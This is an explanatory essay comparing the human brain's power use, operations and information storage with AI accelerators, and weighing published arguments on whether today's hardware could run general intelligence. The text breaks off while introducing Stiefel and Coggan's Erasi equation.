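# Comparing the human brain with AI hardware: energy, information storage and whether today's machines suffice for general intelligence

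## What is being compared: power, operations, storage and bandwidth

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and, on most estimates, stores less data than a large video archive. Some writers conclude that existing computers must already be big enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and that only the software is missing. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Riaz's magazine article *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (September 2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the vast infrastructure that AI systems can need to reproduce even a small part of what the brain does. *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* (Spalding, 2026) quotes a comparison by Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Madhavan estimates that the brain performs the equivalent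 of 10^18 mathematical operations a second, and that the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge draws 20 megawatts, a million times as much power, to do the same.

Both arguments mix different kinds of quantities. Power is the rate at which a machine or an organ uses energy, measured in watts (joules per second). Energy is the total it uses, measured in joules or watt-hours (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Neither determines how many operations a machine performs each second, how much data it holds, or how quickly it can move that data to where it is processed. "Enough" is also ambiguous, because a machine that can run a finished AGI might be far too small to have produced it.

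### How physiologists arrived at 20 watts

No one can wire a power meter to a living brain, so physiologists work out its consumption from the fuel it takes out of the blood. Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, published what were then the only quantitative figures for the normal human brain. Fourteen healthy young men inhaled a gas mixture containing 15% nitrous oxide for ten minutes. Meanwhile the researchers drew blood from an artery and from the internal jugular vein, which drains the brain. Their method rests on the Fick principle: what an organ takes up equals what arrives in arterial blood minus what leaves in venous blood. After ten minutes the brain and the blood leaving it hold nitrous oxide at practically the same concentration, so the venous sample also reveals how much gas the brain has absorbed. Blood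 flow, in cubic centimetres per 100 grams of brain per minute, is then

flow = 100 × V(10) / ∫ (A − V) dt,

where A and V are the arterial and venous concentrations, V(10) is the venous concentration at ten minutes, and the integral runs over those ten minutes. Multiplying the flow by the oxygen that the blood loses on its way through gives the oxygen the brain burns. Kety and Schmidt found 3.3 cubic centimetres a minute per 100 grams. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms that makes 46 cubic centimetres a minute, and since a litre of oxygen releases about 21 kilojoules when it burns glucose, the power is about 16 watts.

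The brain's power use can also be calculated from the glucose it consumes. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses 77 milligrams a minute as the typical figure for a young adult. At 15.6 joules per milligram, this is 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. Researchers now usually measure glucose use with positron emission tomography (PET). *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Volunteers receive a radioactive relative of glucose that brain cells take up as they do glucose but cannot fully break down, so it stays in the tissue and its radiation shows where glucose is being used. The gap between 16 and 20 watts hardly matters when the machines being compared with the brain draw hundreds of watts or megawatts.

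Where one draws the boundary matters more. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its resting energy, or roughly 20 watts, so the body that keeps it alive draws about 100 watts. (A chip likewise needs a server, a power supply and cooling.) The comparison also depends on how much of the brain's power is counted toward a given task. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking uses only 5% more energy than rest, which is one watt for a 20-watt brain. Counting all 20 watts therefore gives twenty times the energy of counting only the increase. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, argues for counting the brain's total power, because the brain cannot switch off its other work while a person talks or reads. That seems fairer when the question is what it takes to keep a mind running, but it would be misleading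 as a measure of the energy one additional thought uses.

### Neurons, synapses and where the energy goes

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. When the combined effect of these signals crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon, to synapses on other neurons. Synapses differ in strength, which is how far an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron towards firing. Neuroscientists think these strengths hold much of what a brain has learned.

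Almost every comparison starts from 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this number to the brains of four men and calculated that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely found, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Synapse counts are even less certain. Olin-Ammentorp uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15, or roughly one thousand to ten thousand per neuron. Lennie's figures allow a partial check for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its 475,000 cubic millimetres of tissue, at 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, would contain about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses.

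Most of these synapses are inactive at any moment. Neurons in a monkey's cortex can fire up to 100 times a second during a task, but the average over all neurons is far lower, and Lennie calculated an upper limit for it from the energy supply. A single spike in human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the compound that cells make from glucose and oxygen and use for energy. After the energy needed to keep cells alive and electrically ready, the remaining ATP supports only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. If every doubtful assumption is set to favor lower energy use per spike, the rate rises to 0.94. Olin-Ammentorp uses 0.7. About one spike per second is therefore a reasonable round number, though probably high for the cortex.

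Newer estimates of how the brain divides its energy give spikes a smaller share. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) calculated that in rodents spikes take 47% of the energy for signalling, the currents they set off in receiving neurons 34%, and keeping resting cells electrically charged 13%. The share for spikes was too high because, as the later review *Synapses* explains, Attwell and Laughlin had extrapolated from the squid's giant axon, which leaks more ions with each spike than a vertebrate's axon does. In the budget that Jamadar and colleagues now give for grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most synapses, synaptic transmission takes 49%, spikes 9% and resting charge 20%. White matter, which consists mainly of long-distance axons, spends only 18% of its energy on signalling.

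Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy used for computing from the energy used to carry signals. They counted spikes and the release of chemical transmitter as communication, and only the neuron's own combining of inputs as computation. By that definition, cortical computation used 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than twenty times as much. In a revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), they halved the figure for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. These figures measure power supplied as ATP, which captures only part of the energy in glucose, so they are not shares of the brain's 20 watts. The exact ratio is unreliable because it changed so much between versions and depends heavily on the definition of computation,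 but in both versions communication used far more energy than computation.

Erasing one bit of information at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation, though it accounts for only a small share of the brain's energy use, is still 10^8 times less efficient than physics allows.

### Parameters, operations and memory in a chip

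An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network multiplies most of these by an input and adds each product to a running sum, which is why people compare a parameter with a synapse. The comparison is loose, and Olin-Ammentorp, who uses it to estimate the brain's efficiency, calls equating neurotransmitter release with a multiplication "undoubtedly reductive".

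During training, the computer runs the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Inference is running the finished network, for instance to answer a question. Both consist mostly of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

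A FLOP count means little without the precision of the numbers. Frontier's 10^18 FLOP/s refers to 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations require, whereas neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer. Accelerators are chips built for this low-precision arithmetic. One of them, Nvidia's H100, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to Nvidia's specification. A thousand H100s therefore match Frontier's operations per second, at lower precision, on about 0.7 megawatts for the chips alone. Using that power figure and the same estimate for the brain reduces Madhavan's factor of a million to about 35,000.

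Memory bandwidth is the amount of data per second that can pass between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, which can work only on data that has reached them. Moving this data takes substantial energy as well as time. According to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a study of brain-like network designs, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. In the brain, the strength of a synapse acts at the synapse itself, so it does not have to be fetched.

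### One brain beside one H100

The H100 dates from 2022 and Nvidia has since brought out stronger chips, but it remains in wide use and makes a convenient yardstick.

| Quantity | One human brain | One Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 W, nearly constant | Up to about 700 W |
| Operations | No agreed count; 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving somewhat under one spike a second | About 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits |
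| Storage | 59 to 590 terabytes on Olin-Ammentorp's estimate; others differ | 80 gigabytes of main memory |
| Memory bandwidth | No direct counterpart | 3.3 terabytes a second |

Neither the brain nor the H100 leads in every row. A single H100 performs more operations per second than the brain if one spike at one synapse counts as one operation, which is a large assumption. But the brain stores about 700 to 7,000 times as much as the H100, which draws about 35 times as much power. Newer chips have more memory, but still less than the brain. The largest memory among 170 accelerators in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used is 288 gigabytes.

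Memory bandwidth can limit a chip's speed far more than its rate of arithmetic does. Suppose that a language model has 40 billion parameters of 16 bits each, which would just fill the H100's 80 gigabytes if intermediate results needed no room. To produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) for a single user, the chip must read every parameter once and perform about two operations with it. The arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds and the reading takes 24, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would gain the user almost nothing. Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means using each parameter fetched from memory for many requests at once. Batching raises the chip's total output but does not produce the tokens for any single request faster.

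The video archive is a poor yardstick for a related reason. It sits on disks, and nobody needs to read all of it many times a second. A hard disk delivers a few hundred megabytes a second, so reading the same 80 gigabytes from one disk would take about five minutes per token. Enough disks to hold any plausible estimate of the brain's contents are cheap and fit in a cupboard, but they are too slow to serve as a model's working memory.

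### Four readings of "is the hardware enough?"

Hardware sufficiency is the claim that some possible software would make a given set of existing machines an AGI. The claim has at least four versions, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The single-machine reading, which is closest to the lightbulb comparison, is whether one existing machine can run one AGI at human speed. People speak at only about 200 words a minute in conversation. But a machine that serves a single mind gains little from batching, so the size and bandwidth of its memory matter as much as its FLOP/s.

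On the data-centre reading, the claim is that existing machines are enough to run an AGI when thousands of them work together. This is weaker than the single-machine claim and follows from it. Storage adds up across chips, so between about 740 and 7,400 H100s would hold the 59 to 590 terabytes in the table, and the largest AI data centres contain far more accelerators than that. The difficulty is instead the links between chips, which are slower than the memory inside each one.

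On the training reading, existing machines suffice if they can find the right parameters for an AGI in a tolerable time, say months. The relevant quantities are the total number of operations over that period and the energy and data they consume. A program that could run on a desktop computer might exist in principle even if no data centre on Earth could discover it. The reverse case, hardware that can train a network but not run it, hardly arises, because training involves running the network repeatedly. The brain offers no clean figure for comparison because, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, it has no separate phases of training and inference, and its 20 watts power both learning and acting.

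Under the last reading, the wage reading, hardware is enough only if it can run an AGI for less than a human would earn for the same work. Power matters here only through its price. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that draws 10 kilowatts, as much as five hundred brains, costs one dollar an hour in electricity. It could still undercut most workers in rich countries if the chips, with their cost spread over their working life, were cheap enough.

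## The view that present hardware is already enough

The argument for hardware sufficiency takes four steps.

1. A human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts and with a limited store of information.
2. Existing machines draw far more power than that and hold more data.
3. So a shortage of physical resources is not what keeps existing machines from being AGIs.
4. The obstacle must therefore be software: nobody has yet found the right algorithms.

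Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise that the brain, 1.4 kilograms of tissue, achieves general intelligence on the power of a dim lightbulb. This shows that general intelligence does not require a power station, but it doesn't show that present chips are sufficient. That conclusion also requires two conversion rates, one from watts to useful computation and one from stored bytes to usable knowledge.

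Suppose that a machine draws P_m watts and gets e_m useful operations out of each joule, while the brain draws P_b watts and gets e_b. The machine keeps up with the brain only if

P_m × e_m ≥ P_b × e_b.

An H100 draws 35 times as much power as a brain, so it can keep up as long as the brain does no more than 35 times as much useful work per joule. The chip performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 operations a second, it gets 5 × 10^12 from a joule, only 3.5 times as many as the chip, and the H100 is ten times as fast overall. If the brain does 10^18 operations a second, Madhavan's figure, it is 35,000 times as efficient as the chip, and the H100 falls short by a factor of a thousand. Both calculations use the same 20 watts for the brain, so its power consumption can't show which estimate is right.

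The exchange rate between synapses and bytes is harder to estimate. It depends on how much memory a machine needs to hold what a person knows, in a form it can use as quickly as a person thinks. A disk full of films may hold more bytes than a brain, but very few of those bytes would help a machine plan a journey or repair a pump. If the brain uses a thousand synapses to store what a chip can hold in one byte, a small memory might be enough.

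A large power draw is also ambiguous on its own, because the machine may have capacity to spare or may waste most of the power. An old filament bulb uses several times as much electricity as an LED and gives no more light. In *Computers versus Brains*, a short magazine piece, Fischetti (2011) wrote that Japan's K supercomputer was four times as fast as a brain and held ten times as much data, while using as much electricity as 10,000 homes. The electricity use is not evidence that K could have run a mind. The strongest candidate for such evidence is the fourfold speed advantage, which depends entirely on how one estimates the brain's speed.

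### McCarthy, Moravec and the retina

An older form of the view does not rely on figures for the brain. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, maintained for decades that computers were already fast enough and that only the theory was missing. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) thought that even the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if someone had known how to program them. In his view, if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. McCarthy wrote that chess programs could not divide a position into parts and analyse them separately, as people do, and that Deep Blue made up for this with many millions of times as much computation.

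The roboticist Hans Moravec, a former student of McCarthy's, came to the opposite conclusion. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer see in stereo, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even this one function of the nervous system. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that most researchers at the time believed theoretical breakthroughs were needed instead, and that McCarthy joked these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

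To find out how much more speed a mind would need, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina's output cable has about a million fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A program takes roughly 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work is therefore worth

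10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

The last step is the doubtful one, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec had not always scaled by volume. In 1974 he estimated 10^12 operations a second from a count of switching operations. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later changed to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million. Scaling by that ratio would have given 10^12 again, a hundredth of the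 figure he published.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec reasoned that Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would reconcile the two numbers. But Moravec had no independent evidence for that efficiency. McCarthy took Deep Blue's speed as a measure of how badly people understood chess, not of how much computing the game requires.

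Moravec did not think that affordable hardware in 1998 was enough. The biggest supercomputers managed a few million MIPS, and no one would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He blamed hardware for AI's slow progress, since the computers that researchers could use had stayed at about one MIPS from 1960 to 1990. In the commentary that accompanied the paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if so, one should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec thought McCarthy's school had gone wrong by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", when most of intelligence is unconscious and needs a great deal of both computation and knowledge.

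Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030. The forecast has held up well for arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs that went on sale in 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. (An instruction and a FLOP are different, but close enough for such rough estimates.) The forecast was wrong about memory, however. Moravec gave each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes, and remarked that this fitted a rule of thumb for computers of one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about one four-thousandth of that total. Anyone who thinks such a card could run an AGI has to explain why it would need so much less memory than Moravec estimated for the brain.

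### The price of a brain's worth of hardware in 2015

Disk space is the easiest part of the hardware to buy. *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, estimates that enough of it to hold the contents of a human brain costs $300 to $3,000, based on 10 to 100 terabytes at about $30 a terabyte. AI Impacts took the range in terabytes from what it understood to be the common view among computational neuroscientists, as its page *Information storage in the brain* explains. Over five years of use, the disks cost between 0.7 and 7 cents an hour.

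As an argument that present hardware is enough, this has the same flaw as the video archive, because the storage it counts is only as fast as a disk. AI Impacts did not conclude from it that hardware was sufficient. Using a benchmark of how fast a computer can pass messages through a network, the group estimated that matching the brain's computation would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Storage was at least seventy thousand times cheaper than computing, so its price was little help in predicting when people could afford hardware to match the brain.

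Other ways of counting gave very different prices. Grace (2015), in a blog post for AI Impacts, converted several published estimates of the brain's computation into dollars. Moravec's estimate came to about $3 an hour, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, of 10^16 calculations a second, came to $1,000. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had examined what it would take to emulate a brain at various levels of biological detail. The three levels that its workshop participants found most plausible would have cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour.

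Grace noted that at $3 an hour, the cheap end of this range, a machine already undercuts almost any worker. If Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should therefore have begun by 2015. Since it had not, either the brain does more than Moravec thought or software matters a good deal. Grace wrote that if people were sure the world had passed brain-level hardware without anything happening, they could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. This supports the last step of the sufficiency argument, which infers from adequate hardware that the missing piece is algorithms, but only for someone who already accepts that the hardware is enough. Joe Carlsmith, in a later report for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, about one H100, is enough given the right software.

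### An overhang of hardware over algorithms

A "hardware overhang" exists when computers are already powerful enough for some kind of AI that nobody yet knows how to build. People worry that once someone finds the algorithm, it can immediately run on a great many machines. lsusr (2021), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, predicted this in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, and agreed when a reader pointed out that the title had the term backwards.

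According to lsusr, the neural networks of 2021 used data too inefficiently to beat people in every domain, however much they were scaled up. In lsusr's view, the brain runs on a radically different learning algorithm, which would fit into a handful of scientific papers about as long and difficult as Einstein's from 1905. lsusr predicted that this algorithm would be running at scale on silicon within ten years of its publication, and that within another ten a startup could afford to run it at a scale beyond the smartest human. Asked how sure these predictions were, lsusr answered "at least 10%". Even if they all came true, the hardware of 2021 might still have been inadequate, because chips could improve a lot in twenty years.

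The sequel, *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, reaches the conclusion by elimination, leaving theory as the bottleneck. lsusr argues that data cannot be the bottleneck because the internet contains more of it than a human genome and a human lifetime put together. Programming labour is not the bottleneck either if the core algorithm is as short as lsusr suspects, a suspicion lsusr calls "just gut instinct". lsusr also rules out hardware, arguing that more of it would not bring existing algorithms to human level.

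The step about hardware does not follow, because even if existing algorithms would fail on any machine, the right algorithm might still need a bigger machine than anyone has. A reader argued that superintelligence could come either from running old algorithms on more hardware or from running new algorithms on old hardware, in which case the question is how far away each is. In a footnote, lsusr considers that the right algorithm might run badly on ordinary computers, but thinks this unlikely because such computers are universal. Universality guarantees that a computer can carry out any algorithm given enough time and memory, but not that it can do so at human speed. So lsusr is betting that the algorithm will run well enough on off-the-shelf chips for a startup to build a superintelligence, and puts the chance at better than even.

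### Byrnes's case for a single gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, has tried to supply the conversion rates missing from these arguments. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) is about an AGI that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. Byrnes assumes that people have known how to build one for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient, then asks how much computing power it would need to run. He discusses training only as an aside.

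Byrnes puts a 75% probability on such an AGI running at human speed on one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090, and 85% on it running at a fifth of human speed or better on a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033. This is far from the consensus. At the time, the median forecast of 108 people on the site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, thousands of times what the card can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had gone further than Byrnes, saying he would not be surprised if humans eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably get it to run on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts the 286 would be enough, because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory and he thinks the world is too complicated for so little stored knowledge.

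#### Computation

Byrnes starts from the premise that an AGI need not compute more than a brain does. He accepts that evolution has tuned the brain to some extent, but thinks a small team could reproduce that tuning by trial and error. Others expect programmers to remain far behind because, they argue, evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery.

Byrnes then takes Carlsmith's estimate that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second and lowers the top of the range to 10^14. Carlsmith's upper figure assumes 10^15 synapses firing once a second. Byrnes thinks 10^14 is a much better guess for the number of synapses and 0.1 per second a better guess for the rate. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at each synapse, and Byrnes uses 1, citing work in which part of what a neuron does with its inputs amounts to simple logic. The result is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly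 what the RTX 4090 can do.

Byrnes calls this bound very conservative because it counts every operation the brain's neurons perform, and a programmer who understood the algorithm would not have to copy the neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Playable emulators ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, while a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful one struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine. For the brain, Byrnes would be comfortable with a reduction of about a hundredfold, though he says he offers no justification for that number.

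He may need the saving in computation, because if each spike at a synapse takes 100 FLOP to reproduce instead of 1, the bound rises to 10^16 FLOP/s and the gaming PC is a hundred times too slow. The difference would hardly matter for a data centre.

#### Memory

Byrnes addresses the problem that Moravec's forecast left open by estimating that an adult brain stores perhaps 10 gigabytes or less, a ten-thousandth of what a byte per synapse would suggest. He starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and he guesses that they would compress to about 100 gigabytes without much loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains a hundred times as much information as any one person about the subjects language models cover, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects, so a person would store about one gigabyte of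 such information. If this kind of knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that a person would accumulate 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he thinks is too much if anything.

Byrnes suggests that a brain would use 100 trillion synapses to store 100 billion bits partly because it cannot reuse one set of parameters in many places. An image-recognition network can apply the same edge-detecting parameters to every part of a picture, whereas each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately. More generally, a synapse calculates as well as stores, so a piece of knowledge used in a thousand different calculations might need a thousand synapses.

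The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so if everything the AGI knows fits in 10 gigabytes, it could go through all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires even that. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

One reader objected that this is circular, because it assumes that a 2022 language model already held everything that human-level language requires. In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after another reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. Even well compressed, these would take up about 3 gigabytes and possibly much more. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs to learn. He now said that a good learner keeps track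 of an enormous number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up.

He kept his probabilities as they were, saying that his other guesses left enough slack, but the change matters more than he allows. At 100 gigabytes, the AGI's knowledge no longer fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the rest would have to come from the PC's much slower main memory. Even if it all fit, the card could read through it only ten times a second. A single gaming PC could then suffice only if most of a mind's knowledge goes unused most of the time. In 2023, that assumption had been an extra margin of safety.

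#### What could make him wrong

Byrnes worries most that researchers will build AGI without some principle that the brain uses to save computation, and will make up for it with scale for years afterwards. His next concern is unknown unknowns, followed by the chance that his reasoning about memory is confused and an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes after all. He thinks people are less likely to get stuck with a needlessly complicated algorithm of which only a small part is useful.

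Chess gives some support to his optimism. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes did a rough check. He believes a neural network that plays this well has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. This is much closer to McCarthy's view of chess than to Moravec's. But the result may not carry over to science, where nobody yet knows what an efficient program would look like, as Christiano himself cautioned.

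Two years later, Byrnes (2025) extended the claim to training. In *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*, he guesses that about one consumer gaming card will be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch as well as to run it. He thinks large language models will never reach that level because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that no one has discovered yet. His evidence that this core exists is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar repeating units. Its design fits into a fairly small genome, and it let humans invent farming and rockets, though evolution had not prepared it for either.

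One objection is that if the core were so simple, someone would have found it already. Byrnes replied that a discovery can be simple in hindsight and still very hard to make. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which might have an elegant proof that nobody had found. He expects language models to be at most a useful tool in the search for the new kind of algorithm, but his claim about hardware does not depend on who finds it. The claim does require that such an algorithm exists, and until someone writes it down, no experiment on a gaming PC can show that he is wrong.

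### One machine or a thousand

Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of the 2023 post, agrees with Byrnes that knowledge of algorithms is the bottleneck but disagrees with him about whether a gaming PC is enough. He thinks compact storage requires extra computation, so an AGI that ran efficiently would need much more memory than Byrnes estimates. He calculated that a brain-sized model with 10^14 synapses would need about a hundred RTX 4090s to read its parameters fast enough.

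Cannell's own proposal avoids this problem by running many minds together. In the discussion of his essay *Brain efficiency: much more than you wanted to know*, he wrote that about 1,000 GPUs could already run 1,000 AGIs if anyone knew the brain's remaining secrets. All of the AGIs would share one set of parameters, so each parameter fetched from memory would serve many of them, as in batching. On this view, present hardware is sufficient at the scale of a data centre, but this does not mean that one GPU could run one AGI, even though the average is one each.

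Each of Cannell's AGIs would draw about a kilowatt, which he estimates is a hundred times the power of a brain and ten times that of a whole human body. Neither he nor Byrnes thinks such a gap matters much, because electricity is cheap compared with human labor. Byrnes calculated that even a thousandfold gap would bring the electricity bill to only $2 an hour, and Cannell estimates that workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. Someone can therefore accept that present chips are very inefficient and still hold that they are sufficient for general intelligence.

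### How many minds would the world's data centres power?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by the energy news site Enlit World in April 2026 (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, enough to power about 2.8 billion brains at 20 watts each. Taken at face value, this is a large surplus, equal to the brainpower of a third of humanity.

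The number changes completely with the power one allows for each mind.

| Power allowed for one mind | Minds on 55 gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 20 W, a human brain | 2.8 billion |
| 100 W, a human body at rest | 550 million |
| 450 W, one RTX 4090 by Nvidia's rating, without the rest of the PC | 120 million |
| 1 kW, Cannell's estimate | 55 million |
| 20 MW, Madhavan's comparison with Frontier | 2,800 |

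The top row assumes that chips are as efficient as neurons, which even the optimists don't believe. If a gaming PC is enough to run an AGI, as Byrnes suggests, there could still be more than a hundred million AGIs, but on Madhavan's figures all the world's data centres could run only about as many minds as there are people in a large village.

Even the lower rows are generous, because they assign all the electricity to running AGIs. Much of it actually goes to cooling, storage, and ordinary work such as websites and company databases, on machines that may be poorly suited to running neural networks. The division also assumes that each AGI's knowledge fits into memory that the chips can read quickly enough. It counts only the power needed to run AGIs that already exist and leaves out the power needed to train the first one.

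## The view that present hardware falls far short

Pessimists think that a brain does vastly more useful work per joule than any chip. If so, matching a brain could take more electricity than any country generates. They also worry that a mind needs one parameter, or many, for every synapse. In that case, today's largest models are tiny by comparison, and nobody may be able to run one that is big enough.

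Madhavan's comparison with Frontier puts the brain ahead by a factor of a million. Other comparisons put the factor at a trillion or more. The credibility of these estimates depends mostly on how they calculate the amount of computing a brain does.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

In a short essay for Edge's collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a machine with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts) at the efficiency of the computers then in use. He said this was within a factor of two of all the power humanity consumed. He put the brain's power use at 10 watts, which makes the machine less efficient by a factor of 10^12. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Krauss thought so many doublings very unlikely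 unless computers came to work in an essentially different way.

He did not explain how much computation he took a brain to perform, so Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, worked backwards from the power. By Sandberg's estimate, the average computer in the world used about 25 nanojoules per operation. Krauss's figure therefore implies

10^13 watts ÷ (25 × 10^-9 joules per operation) = 4 × 10^20 operations per second.

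Nearly all the published estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected in 2008 are lower than the figure Krauss needs. The one in the same range is by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counts processing elements far smaller than neurons, possibly as small as single protein molecules. The median in AI Impacts' own collection of estimates was 10^18, which is 1/400 of Krauss's figure.

Sandberg, who doubts that brain energy puts any useful limit on AI, also had a more practical objection to Krauss's estimate. By 2015, graphics processors that drew about a hundred watts could turn speech into text with some success. A hundred watts is 10^-11 of Krauss's 10 terawatts, so by his figures such a chip should have had 10^-11 of a brain's ability, or less than one neuron's worth. Recognising speech takes only a small part of a brain, but surely more than that.

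Krauss's timetable was also too slow. Sandberg cites Koomey's law, a trend in which the energy per operation halves every 1.57 years, so 40 doublings of efficiency would take 63 years. The average computer in use in 2015 was also a poor guide to that year's hardware, because many of the machines were old. Nvidia's Titan X, a 2015 graphics card, used 0.04 nanojoules per operation, so Titan X cards could have performed 4 × 10^20 operations a second on 16 gigawatts. H100s would need 280 megawatts, at lower precision. That is still 28 million times the power Krauss assumed for the brain, but a single mid-sized power station could supply it.

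### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, set out their assumptions in full, which makes their argument much easier to examine. They ask how much power an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans, would draw on present chips. Their answer is the "Erasi equation", short for Energy Requirement of Artificial SuperIntelligence:

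E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of human brains that the ASI has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed them. They set s to 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often compare the step from humans to an ASI with the step from apes to humans.

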